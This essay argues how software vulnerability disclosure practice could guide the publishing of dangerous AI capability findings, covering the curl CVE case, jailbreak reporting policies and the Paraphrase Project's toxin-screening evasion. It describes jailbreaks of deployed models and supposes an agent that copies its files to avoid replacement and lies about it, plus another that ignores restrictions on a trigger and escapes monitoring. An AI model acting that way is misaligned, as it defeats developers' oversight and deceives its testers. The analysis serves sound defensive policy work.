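# Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure as a Model for Publishing Evidence of Dangerous AI Capabilities

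## How software vulnerabilities are reported, fixed and published

An AI developer that finds a dangerous capability in one of its models may want to pause work immediately but withhold the evidence until it is safe to publish. Whether outsiders should accept this delay is an open question. The closest working precedent is in software security, where researchers report a flaw privately before publishing it.

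In coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), whoever finds a security flaw tells those who can fix it, and the details become public after a fix or a deadline. Much of the vocabulary comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled such reports since 1988. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) defines a vulnerability as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to break a system's security policy, including an unwritten one. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Some exploits, called "proofs of concept", only prove that the flaw is real, while others serve to attack systems. Security researchers call a vulnerability a zero-day while no patch for it exists, after the number of days the vendor has had to repair it. CERT/CC avoids the term because people use it in several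 senses.

### The people involved

CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* sets out five roles. The finder identifies the flaw and the reporter notifies the vendor. These are usually the same person, and "finder" commonly covers both. The vendor is the company or project that maintains the flawed product, and is usually best placed to repair the flaw at its source. Deployers, or users, must install the repair, and range from a bank's IT department to anyone with a phone. A coordinator is a third party, such as CERT/CC, that receives reports and organises the response. Finders turn to one when they cannot reach the vendor, when many vendors have built the same flawed component into their products, or when finder and vendor disagree about whether the flaw matters. One organisation may hold several roles. A cloud company is often both vendor and deployer of the same software, and CERT/CC has played all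 five roles at various times.

Attackers have no role in the disclosure process, but the risk they pose shapes it. CERT/CC describes everything after a flaw's discovery in terms of two questions that the people who know about it repeatedly ask: what to do about it, and who else needs to know what, and when. Each additional person told can help with the repair but could also leak the information. Attackers may already know about the flaw, and the finder usually has no way to tell. CERT/CC says the aim is to help defenders act without adding to attackers' advantage, and concedes that no formula determines how to balance the two.

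### From discovery to installation

Two international standards cover different parts of the vendor's work. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how to receive vulnerability reports and publish information about remedies (ISO, 2018), and ISO/IEC 30111 covers the steps in between. ISO wrote 29147 for vendors that choose to practise disclosure, so it is not binding by itself. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* adapts the sequence in 30111 to six phases, from discovery to deployment. BSI's *Cybersecurity multi-party coordinated vulnerability disclosure and handling* starts earlier, with preparation, because a vendor needs an address to which strangers can write and somebody who reads the messages. CERT/CC often finds vendors that are not ready to receive a report.

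People can find a vulnerability by deliberately searching with testing tools or by noticing something odd while using the software. The finder may then do nothing, which CERT/CC treats as a legitimate choice, or send the vendor a private report with enough detail to reproduce the problem. After a report, those who know the details agree not to publish them for a period called an embargo. A leak becomes more likely as more parties learn the details and as the embargo gets longer.

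Next the vendor's engineers validate the report by checking that the flaw is real and deciding how urgent it is. They write and test a patch, tell the finder when they expect to release it, and may let the finder test it too. Other vendors that use the flawed component sometimes receive the patch early and in confidence. Towards the end of the embargo, the vendor and the finder each draft an advisory, which is a public notice that explains the flaw and where to get the patch. They exchange drafts for comment, and both publish on the agreed day, normally together with the patch.

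The full technical details can come out with the advisory or later. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, waits 30 days after a timely fix to publish its reports so that users can install the fix first. It also sets a deadline, usually 90 days, after which it publishes even if no fix exists.

A patch protects users only after they install it. CERT/CC distinguishes a product, such as Windows 11, from an instance, such as a particular server that runs it. CVD produces a patch for the product, but the owner of each instance has to install it. Attackers exploit the time between a patch's release and its installation, known as the patch gap. They compare the patched program with the old one to see what changed and infer the flaw. Project Zero has found that attackers work out the full details quickly even when the vendor and finder do not disclose them.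 Releasing a software fix therefore reveals most of the information about the flaw, and withholding the write-up afterwards gives users at most a few more weeks to install the patch.

### How the practice arose

CERT/CC was a response to the Morris worm. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program that spread through flaws in common Unix software and slowed or disabled thousands of computers, a sizeable share of the internet at the time. Administrators at different sites worked out defences separately, with no agreed place to exchange them. Within weeks DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, funded CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon as a coordination centre. Under its charter, CERT/CC was to serve as a central point for identifying and correcting vulnerabilities and to help the experts working on them communicate.

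In its early years, CERT/CC kept a reported flaw confidential until the vendor had a patch, and many administrators and researchers came to distrust this arrangement. A vendor under no public pressure could leave a flaw open for months or years. Intruders who had found the same flaw went on using it against people who did not know it existed. Supporters of "full disclosure" therefore published all the details immediately, including exploits, on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which opened in 1993. Vendors answered that this gave working attacks to people who could never have built them, before users had a patch to install. Both the objection to secrecy and the objection to immediate publication are sound.

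The compromise that took hold in the early 2000s was to report a flaw privately and keep the report private for a limited time. Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal drafted an early version in 2002, as a process for "responsible" disclosure. Vendors called it irresponsible to publish without a patch, while finders said the same of leaving a flaw unfixed. CERT/CC now recommends the term "coordinated" because it is neutral between them.

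Google's researchers came to deadlines by experience. For over a decade, by Project Zero's account, they let vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came. After Project Zero introduced fixed deadlines, one vendor responded 40% faster and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These are two unnamed vendors in the team's own account, with no comparison group, so they say little about how much of the improvement the deadlines caused. The direction is what one would expect if vendors had lacked a reason to hurry. (Project Zero uses the term CVD only for the older arrangement, in which the vendor sets the date. CERT/CC's definition covers both.)

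OpenAI, whose AI systems have found zero-days in other people's software, does not commit to publication dates in its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025). It reports flaws privately and usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, with exceptions for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, vendors that do not respond and cases of public interest. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that the company leaves timelines open because it expects its models to find more flaws, and more complicated ones, that may take longer to repair.

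### CVE records

Since 1999 the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program has kept a public list of software vulnerabilities, each with its own number, so that vendors, finders and users can be sure they mean the same flaw. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a CVE record must name at least one product that is or may be affected, give the type or cause of the flaw if known, describe the flaw in prose and point to at least one public source of information. It should also identify the repaired versions. It need not contain an exploit or instructions for reproducing the flaw, so a complete record can omit the most dangerous details.

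MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, issued every CVE number until 2016, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Services Workshop* (2022). The programme then spread the work among numbering authorities, which include vendors, open-source projects, research teams and national incident response teams. The authority whose remit best fits the flaw, often the vendor, gets the first chance to assign a number. If the vendor is not an authority and will not request a number, or if the finder cannot reach the vendor, the finder can apply to MITRE, which is still an authority of last resort.

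An authority can reserve a number before anything about the flaw is public. *Vulnerability Status*, a page of the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes "reserved" as the initial state of a record, when the number is held but the details are unpublished. Finders sometimes obtain a number from MITRE and pass it to the vendor during the embargo, so that the advisories and the record use the same number from the first day. Occasionally a number appears in a public advisory before its record is ready, which MITRE's *Contacting the CVE Program* calls "reserved but public".

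An authority that assigns a number to a flaw must reject the number if neither it nor anyone else discloses the flaw publicly. It may not assign numbers to flaws that nobody expects to disclose. Once it discloses a number, it has 72 hours to publish the record. The CVE Program does not require any particular disclosure policy, so it does not set when an embargo ends.

Two of its rules bear directly on AI. An authority may not assign or refuse a number solely because the product is an AI system. Authorities should also not number flaws in products that have never been publicly available, which would exclude much of what a developer finds in a model before release.

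### One flaw from report to repair

curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, and many applications contain it. In August 2025 Big Sleep, an AI agent that Google built to look for vulnerabilities, found an error in the way curl handles cookies, the small pieces of text that websites store on a visitor's machine. A site can mark a cookie as secure, so that an unencrypted site of the same name cannot replace it. If the unencrypted site tried to do so using a path that consisted of a single slash, curl should have ignored the attempt. According to curl's *Out of bounds read for cookie path* (2025), it read past the end of a block of memory. Depending on what lay there, it could crash or let the unencrypted site overwrite the secure cookie. An attacker had no way to control or guess the contents of that memory, and the curl team rated the severity as low.

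The report reached the curl project on 11 August, and lead developer Daniel Stenberg wrote the patch that evening (*File curl-CVE-2025-9086.patch of Package curl.41691*, 2025). It added six lines and deleted five, with a note that mentioned a leading slash but deliberately left out security. Stenberg's blog post *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) explains that the team adds fixes for low and medium flaws to the public code before the release, so that they get more testing, but doesn't say there why they matter. Fixes for high and critical flaws enter the public code only about 48 hours before the release. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* likewise requires private handling of high and critical flaws and allows the team to discuss other reports openly.

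curl is itself a numbering authority, and the CVE Program's *Out of bounds read for cookie path* (2025) shows that it reserved the number CVE-2025-9086 on 16 August. On 5 September the team alerted a private mailing list of operating-system distributors, who package curl for their own users. On 10 September, thirty days after the report, it released the repaired version together with the advisory. It knew of no active exploits. The CVE record followed on 12 September, within the 72-hour limit.

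Installing the fix took longer. Moroney (2025) opened a ticket, *CVE-2025-9086 curl*, for the Fedora 42 operating system on 12 September, and Fedora closed it with an update on 20 September. OSV's *CVE-2025-9086* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists eleven follow-on advisories from Red Hat and eight from SUSE. In June 2026, almost nine months after the patch, the record gained a list of Siemens industrial network devices that contained the flaw.

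People also kept correcting the facts after the code, the patch and the explanation were public. curl's advisory listed the affected versions as 7.31.0 to 8.15.0, but the record, as curl updated it in September 2026, starts at 8.13.0. Fedora had patched version 8.11.1, which the corrected list leaves out. curl and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, never agreed on the flaw's severity. curl rated it low, and CISA then scored it 7.5 out of 10, which counts as high.

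This case was easy because one team controlled the code, the repair took a few lines, and no attacks were known. It was also typical of curl. Stenberg counted about eighty confirmed vulnerabilities over roughly five years, and only two were rated above medium severity.

### Safety frameworks and pauses in AI

Several AI developers have published safety frameworks, which name the capabilities the company considers dangerous, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon, and the safeguards it should have in place before it builds or releases a model with those capabilities. Early examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023. The company tests a model during or after training, for instance by measuring how much it helps novices with laboratory tasks or whether it can break into a simulated network. If the results reach a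 threshold in the framework, or come too close for the company to rule that out, and the safeguards are not ready, the company may pause, meaning that it stops or delays the model's training, internal use or release. Frameworks differ in how firmly they commit a company to pausing, and companies have revised them. The results that led to the pause are the triggering evidence. People outside the company have good reasons to ask for it, because rival developers may be close to the same capability without knowing it, governments may need to prepare for it, and sceptics may suspect that the company wants publicity or is covering for a technical problem. An outside finder of a software flaw often holds a copy of the report and can publish it if the vendor stalls. A developer that tests its own model is both finder and vendor, so nobody else can publish the results unless the developer has shared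 them.

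## What a dangerous capability finding is and when publishing it adds danger

Strictly, a dangerous capability finding is evidence that a model can do, or substantially help people do, something that could cause severe harm. For example, testers may learn that a model can give substantial help with a weapon. A developer that says it has paused because of something it found could mean this, but it could also mean that its model found a security flaw in another company's software, that somebody got round the model's safeguards, or that testers caught the model deceiving them or ignoring limits they had set. These discoveries are often all called dangerous capability findings, but they differ in who can repair the fault and in how much the evidence would help an attacker.

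| Finding | What is wrong | Who can repair it | How many systems share it | Does the evidence help an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw found by AI | An error in someone's code | The vendor | Every copy of the product, and other products with the same component | Yes, until users install the patch |
| Safeguard bypass | The safeguards fail on certain inputs | The model's developer | Often several developers' models | Yes, until the developer closes it |
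| Dangerous capability | Nothing is broken, but the model is able to do serious harm | The developer can restrict its own model, but nobody else's | Probably any model of similar strength | The model's answers often do, the bare result much less |
| Dangerous behaviour | The model acts against its developer's intentions | The developer, by retraining or closer control | Unclear, but similar training may produce it elsewhere | Usually not |

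### Software flaws and safeguard bypasses

CVD applies unchanged to software flaws found by AI, because neither the repair nor the danger of the report depends on whether the finder was a person. The curl team, for example, put Big Sleep's report through its usual process. OpenSSF's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) counts coordinated disclosure among the fundamentals that AI leaves unchanged, and says that AI instead changes how fast attacks, reports and fixes arrive.

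Others draw a more radical conclusion from that speed. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a post to a security mailing list, Bachmeyer (2026) pointed out that several groups using AI had reported the same flaw while the first report was still under embargo. He argued that people should therefore treat any flaw found with a public model as already known, refuse an embargo and write the patch in the open. Both sides agree that the vendor should write the patch, but they disagree about whether secrecy still gains the vendor any time.

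A safeguard bypass, usually called a jailbreak, is a way of wording a request so that a model gives help it should refuse. Here too, someone owns the faulty part and can repair it. The evidence is also the attack, since anyone who reads the method can immediately try it on the public model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, developed a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request the testers tried, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy.

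Coordinated disclosure fits AI models less well than code, because a program either contains the error or does not, whereas everyone expects a model to make some mistakes. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, give the example of a spam filter. A report that it missed one email is of little use, and even thousands of missed emails may call only for more training data, but an easy, repeatable way past the filter is worth reporting. By that standard, a reliable jailbreak is worth reporting, but a single bad answer usually is not. Developers also change hosted models without telling users which version they are using, so an outsider may be unable to reproduce a flaw after the repair. Jailbreaks are easier to fix than software flaws in one respect, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can repair it for every user at once, with no patch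 gap. The developer cannot do this for copies that people have downloaded.

### Proposals for reporting flaws in models

Anthropic called early on for developers to tell each other about significant risks and mitigations. Its undated statement *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* uses CVD as its model and mentions a pilot with other AI labs. Most of the detailed proposals since then have come from outside researchers, who first had to define what counts as a flaw.

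Cattell and colleagues noticed that many serious complaints about models, such as bias against a group of users, do not meet the security definition of a vulnerability. They proposed the word "flaw" for any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design. Developers would state the intent and scope in an extended model card, which describes a model and its uses. Common uses that the developer had not foreseen would come into scope later. An independent panel would settle disputes, so that a developer could not dismiss a valid report by insisting that the model was working as intended. Organisers tested the scheme, including the panel, at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024.

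In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed standard report forms, rules for testers and legal protection for people who test in good faith. They also proposed coordination centres that would forward each report to whoever subscribed to its tags, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025). For instance, Meta could subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency could subscribe to reports about cybersecurity.

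In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) reviewed the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Only 46, which they classed as proactive, explained how to report any AI flaws. Another 115 did not address AI flaws, and 103 were classed as restrictive because they rejected AI reports or had no reporting channel. Policies that mentioned AI accepted reports of familiar security failures more readily than reports of jailbreaking. All nine mentions of unauthorised access to data put it in scope, compared with three of eleven mentions of jailbreaking.

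Some companies justified the exclusions by calling the behaviour expected, and others said they saw no measurable security impact. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Google's first point makes sense if security means protecting one customer from another, but not if a jailbreak draws out help with a weapon, because the likely victims are not users of the product. British officials have been more receptive. Professional Security reported that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre have suggested principles for disclosure and bounty programmes devoted to safeguard bypasses.

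Where a reporting channel exists, its terms may forbid the finder from ever publishing. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) found that, among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both companies required a non-disclosure agreement for jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's agreement covered even jailbreaks the company had already fixed, and OpenAI's covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper had also emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a serious jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave both find jailbreaks professionally and write from the finder's side, but the contract terms they quote support their complaint about secrecy.

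Their proposed agreement would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but let the finder describe the work in general terms after a fix or a set period. It would also let the finder tell governments and any other developer whose model has the same weakness. In the longer run, they want an independent clearinghouse to grade reports, alert every affected developer under a limited embargo and publish figures on how long fixes take. Anthropic already runs something closer to what they propose for cyber jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model. Anyone can report without a non-disclosure agreement, publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and inform other vendors.

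Reaching those other vendors takes a finder a long time. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared twelve reporting systems in *FLARE-AI* and saw little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models might share a flaw. They built a tool that turns one report into a standard file for several recipients. CERT/CC will review reports that arrive this way and can issue CVE numbers for them, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. When Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre announced the tool in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026), it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, so its effect on repairs is still unknown.

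All these schemes are mainly for outsiders who find a fault in a system that people already use. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in its own unreleased model is not an outsider, and it often has no fault to correct.

### Capabilities, behaviours and information hazards

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, separates vulnerabilities from dangerous capabilities in its own information sharing. Its *Information Sharing Incident Reporting and Incident Response Frontier AI Risks* lists jailbreaks under vulnerabilities, and advanced cyber abilities and help with weapons of mass destruction under "capabilities of concern". A model that can troubleshoot a virology experiment has not malfunctioned. The ability that makes it useful to a vaccine researcher would also make it useful to an attacker, and the danger of a jailbreak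 depends on which abilities it exposes.

Evidence of a capability is also less definite than a bug report. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites research in which leading models surpassed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology laboratory protocols. It also describes models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos as increasingly able to carry out cyberattacks by themselves. Yet some developers have reported only that they could not rule out harmful abilities in biology, chemistry or cyber, and current tests are generally too weak to do so. The evidence that triggers a pause may therefore be a set of test scores that did not rule out a harmful ability, and it need not include a working attack.

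Evidence of dangerous behaviour concerns what a model tends to do with its abilities. The previous year's edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), calls these tendencies propensities and treats them as something testers must measure in addition to capabilities. A model may be able to deceive its users but never do so, or it may try often but do it badly.

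To decide what a developer may reasonably withhold, it helps to ask how information causes harm. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of his categories apply here:

- A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An idea hazard lies in a general idea, which may be all that a capable reader needs. Sometimes the mere demonstration that a thing is possible encourages others to attempt it.
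- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public. There are countless ways to do harm, and an adversary saves effort if somebody singles out the best ones.

Bostrom also warned that clumsy secrecy can backfire, because an adversary who notices the concealment may conclude that the secret is valuable.

A developer needs a way to weigh these risks against the uses of the information. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) advised biologists to consider how much a result would help both good and bad actors, then disclose it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones. By this test, an alarming fact may still be safe to publish if attackers could do little with it and defenders could do a lot.

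### The layers of a finding

A developer can rarely judge whether publishing a whole finding would add danger, but it can judge each part separately: the finding's existence, its domain, its severity, how the testers obtained it, and the actual prompts and outputs.

Knowing that a finding exists helps an attacker very little. Rival developers may learn that a capability is within reach, which is the mildest form of idea hazard, but most of them will already expect stronger models to have stronger abilities. Disclosing the domain becomes more dangerous as the developer names it more precisely. "Biology" gives away almost nothing, while the name of a particular laboratory technique could direct an attacker's search. Severity is usually safe to state, for example as a score compared with human experts' scores. But if the model is already on sale, attackers can also learn from a high score which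 model to use.

Most of the test method is also safe to publish. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests, with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. A report should state how many questions the test had, who or what graded the answers, which version of the model was tested, and what result would have shown that the ability was absent. In one sample passage, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level laboratory skill, because novices reach that score. A reader can judge the developer's conclusion from these details without learning anything about weapons.

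The exception is elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model through instructions, extra tools or further training. *The Singapore Consensus* of 2025 notes that methods for drawing out *more* dangerous capabilities, as opposed to testing for them, could be sensitive to share. An attacker could use the same methods on another model.

Most of the danger in publishing a capability finding comes from the prompts and outputs. A prompt is useful only to someone with access to a model that will answer it, while an output, such as a working exploit or a corrected laboratory procedure, is useful without any model. If the model is unreleased and well guarded, publishing the prompts may do little immediate harm, but publishing the outputs could do a great deal. A prompt that jailbreaks a public model is dangerous as soon as it is published.

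Even this layer can be partly published. McCaslin and colleagues print a mock test question about modifying a pathogen, with the pathogen, the trait and the laboratory steps blacked out. Readers can still see the structure of the task, the approximate length of the longer deletions and a note that the question was of medium difficulty. If a developer has to leave out details that readers would need, an independent body can inspect those details and add a statement to the report.

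The industry's own guidance is more cautious. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a March 2025 brief, sorts results into those for the public, those for trusted experts and those to keep private. Information is shared more widely only when there is high confidence that this is safe. That is a reasonable default for detailed biological results. But disclosure deadlines in software made vendors justify delay, and applying this default to every layer would instead make researchers justify publishing.

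### Three invented findings

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model on cyber tasks. While breaking into a simulated company network, the model finds forty unknown flaws in widely used software. The developer could publish the existence, domain and severity of this result at once, because attackers already know that AI helps with hacking, and defenders would learn that they have less time than they thought. The forty exploits are extremely dangerous, but each concerns a product with a vendor, so the developer can report them through CVD. As users install the patches, the exploits lose most of their value to attackers. Patching does not make the elicitation methods less useful, so the developer has a better case for withholding them.

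Now suppose the model outperforms specialists at planning and correcting a procedure that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The developer can still say that it has a serious biological finding and how the model's score compares with the specialists' scores. Naming the procedure would create an idea hazard, and publishing the corrected steps would create a data hazard. No vendor can patch human biology, so the steps could remain dangerous for decades. More of the test method is sensitive than in the cyber case, because the choice of questions may reveal which steps experts consider hardest, and the marking scheme contains the answers. Outsiders will have to rely on someone else to inspect much of the evidence. A separate proposal, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, concerns who should receive that evidence.

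In the last case, an agent (a model that carries out tasks with computer tools) learns during a test that its developer plans to replace it. It copies its files to another machine and then denies it. The developer could publish nearly all of this: the result, the set-up, the number of trials and the full transcript with passwords and staff names removed. A criminal gains nothing from knowing that the agent lied to its testers. Other developers could run the same test on their own models the next day, and outside researchers, including sceptics, could read the instructions to check whether they had pushed the agent towards the behaviour.

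### When an embargo is justified

Any embargo prevents outsiders from checking the claim and keeps people with the same problem from knowing to look for it. Software vendors can justify this because the details would help attackers before users could protect themselves. Without that danger, an embargo has no security benefit. A developer should therefore withhold only the layers that would help someone do harm, and publish the others when it pauses. Much evidence of dangerous behaviour has no such layer, so there is little reason to embargo it.

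Developers also need time to confirm surprising results, and they may want to protect personal data or trade secrets. These reasons can justify a short delay or some deletions, but they have nothing to do with attackers. Embarrassment does not justify delay, although a company can easily describe an embarrassing result as hazardous. Current commitments do little to prevent this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that "aims" to share relevant information with governments if a capability poses a serious unmitigated risk. The assessors found that the developer had discretion over what to share and had not committed to publishing its evaluation reports.

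The best counterexample is a behavioural finding that can itself be used as an attack. Testers might discover that an agent ignores its restrictions whenever its input contains a certain kind of text, and that the developer's monitoring doesn't detect this. Anyone who can put such text on a web page or in an email that the agent reads could then make the agent act against its user. Publishing the trigger would therefore be as dangerous as publishing a jailbreak.

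A less familiar danger is that a published finding could help a model itself. Developers train models on public text, and many agents can search the web. A detailed account of which deceptions a monitor failed to catch might help a later model evade the same monitor, even if no human attacker ever used the account.

The counterexample shows that evidence cannot be sorted by type alone, because a behavioural finding can contain dangerous details. This does not justify an embargo on the whole finding. The developer can withhold the trigger and the monitor's blind spot, and still announce that the agent broke its limits, how often it did so and that the monitoring failed. The trigger should then be treated like any other safeguard bypass. The risk that models will learn from what is published is harder to limit, because a description of successful deception could remain useful to them after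 the developer has repaired that monitor. Developers can ask one another to leave such documents out of training data, but cannot be sure that everyone will. That is a reason to withhold the most instructive transcripts for longer, although doing so also hides them from the researchers who build monitors.

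## What would count as a fix

When a software vendor asks a finder to delay publication, both know they are waiting for a patch. A developer that withholds evidence of a dangerous capability has no patch to wait for, so it has to state another release condition, meaning the event or state of safeguards after which it will publish. That condition depends on what the developer accepts as a fix, which for a capability is anything that stops people from using it to cause serious harm.

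### Changing the model or protecting the target

A developer can change the model, restrict who uses it, or secure its weights (the numbers set during training). People outside the company can also strengthen the defences an attacker would have to get past.

| Fix | What it involves | Who has to act | Does it still protect people once another developer has the capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the model | Removing the ability, or training the model to refuse | The developer | No, unless the other developer does the same |
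| Restricting access | Offering the model, or its riskiest functions, only to vetted users | The developer | No, unless the other developer does the same |
| Securing the weights | Preventing thieves from copying the model | The developer | No |
| Strengthening defences | Repairing software, screening DNA orders, stockpiling treatments | Software vendors, DNA companies, health agencies and others | Yes, if the defence also works against the other model |

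The closest counterpart to a patch is a change to the model, such as leaving dangerous material out of its training data. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* describes a biological model that performed poorly on proteins from viruses that infect humans, and counts this among the precautions that will need further testing. Such a change may not last if people can download the model. Users of the first version of Evo, a model for designing DNA, have been able to train it further on the harmful viral data its developers had removed, according to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*.

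Removing an ability from a model also takes it away from people who need it. Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer at Microsoft, makes this point about protein design in the Microsoft Research podcast *More AI-resilient biosecurity with the Paraphrase Project* (2025). A developer can look at a picture and decide that its model should not have produced it, but can't judge a protein by looking at it, and a tool that designs useful proteins can also design harmful ones. Wittmann would therefore put most safeguards in the wider system and fewer in the model.

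Restricting access keeps the ability available to some people. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes this for biology, with stricter access for riskier tools. The restriction works only while the developer controls every copy of the model's weights. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters or user checks, and can train it further. Securing the weights therefore preserves the other two fixes, but doesn't protect against a model that somebody else has built.

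Defences in the outside world do not depend on which model an attacker uses. A repaired web server resists an exploit written by any model, or by a person. Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, describes an additional advantage for defenders in biology in the same podcast. A biological design cannot hurt anyone until somebody makes it, so companies that supply the materials can stop an attack that began on a computer. But the developer does not control these defences. It can promise to retrain its model by a certain date, but it cannot promise that thousands of hospitals will update their software.

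Because of this difference, deciding whether to end a pause is separate from deciding whether to publish, although the two are easily confused. A developer's own safeguards may be enough for it to resume training or release the model, but they are often not enough for it to publish the model's outputs, because an attacker can use those without the model. Only a defence in the outside world can make the outputs safe to publish. Retraining can make prompts nearly harmless, but only if every developer with a comparable model does it. How long any of the first three fixes is worth waiting for therefore depends partly on how soon rivals reach the same capability.

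### When publication helps defenders

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, an early text-generating model, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released the model in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Critics also drew on computer security, arguing that attackers would build such models anyway, that defenders needed to study them, and that secrecy gave poor protection. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version, and one of them pointed out that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month.

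Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, objected that these arguments rested on facts about software that might not hold for AI. In their analysis, publication gives an attacker little if he could have discovered the contents himself or cannot apply them. It most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Defenders gain if they did not already know of the danger and if publication brings more people to work on it. But that work protects people only if an effective solution is possible and can spread without too great a burden.

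Software usually meets both conditions. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many devices install it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 discovery about door locks, when a researcher showed how to work out the master key of a large building from an ordinary key to one of its rooms. The only complete remedy was to abandon the master-key system, which someone would have had to do by hand in every building. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case. Publishing a design for a uranium centrifuge in the 1960s would have helped countries build bombs without helping anyone build a better shelter.

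They argue that much AI misuse is closer to the lock than to the software flaw, because it exploits the way people deal with each other. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit too useful to give up and one no vendor can update. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but somebody would have to run it on private calls, pay for it and put up with false alarms. Attackers can also use a freely available detector to train their own systems to evade it.

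Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would worsen misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They left out the other benefits of open science, such as letting outsiders see what laboratories are doing, and said these could still justify publication.

The argument is strong, but it supports less secrecy than a developer might want. It mainly concerns material an attacker could use, such as code, trained models and detailed methods. Even when no fix is possible, the argument gives a developer no reason to hide the fact that it has found a dangerous capability.

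Whether a fix is possible also depends on how a particular kind of misuse works. When an AI system finds a flaw in someone's code, the fix is an ordinary patch, although the curl flaw showed that patches spread less smoothly than Shevlane and Dafoe's description suggests. A fix can also be possible in biology, where their pessimism looks like it should hold, because people who want to make a protein usually have to order its DNA from a company, and that company can update its software.

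### The Paraphrase Project

Companies that make custom DNA screen both the customer and the requested sequence. Most of their software checks for similarity to known toxins and pathogens. In 2023 Wittmann and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They wanted to know whether free, open-source AI tools could rewrite a toxic protein so that it kept its structure, and perhaps its effect, but no longer resembled the original closely enough for the software to flag it.

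They produced thousands of variants of ricin, a plant poison, entirely on a computer. Two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, ran the variants through their screening software, which did not catch them. Horvitz dates the first technical report to 27 October 2023 in *The Paraphrase Project*. The two men showed it privately to a few contacts, and a biosecurity official at the White House called it the first zero-day in AI and biosecurity.

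The team then borrowed its procedure from computer security, with advice from Microsoft's security staff. It formed a small response group of screening companies, DNA suppliers, biosecurity organisations and government contacts. Jake Beal, whose employer RTX BBN Technologies makes screening software, asked who could safely be told. According to Microsoft Research's *The Paraphrase Project* (2025), they decided that the group could include anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours. Such people already knew almost enough to do harm, so including them added little risk.

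By Wittmann's account, the major screening platforms had a first patch within a week or two. A patch that recognises rewritten ricin might still miss other rewritten toxins, so the group spent the following months on a broader test. It chose 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins that governments already control or worry about and ten from viruses. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports roughly 76,000 variants of these proteins. The group used computer predictions to judge which variants were more likely to work like the originals, then compared how four screening tools handled the variants before and after the tools were patched.

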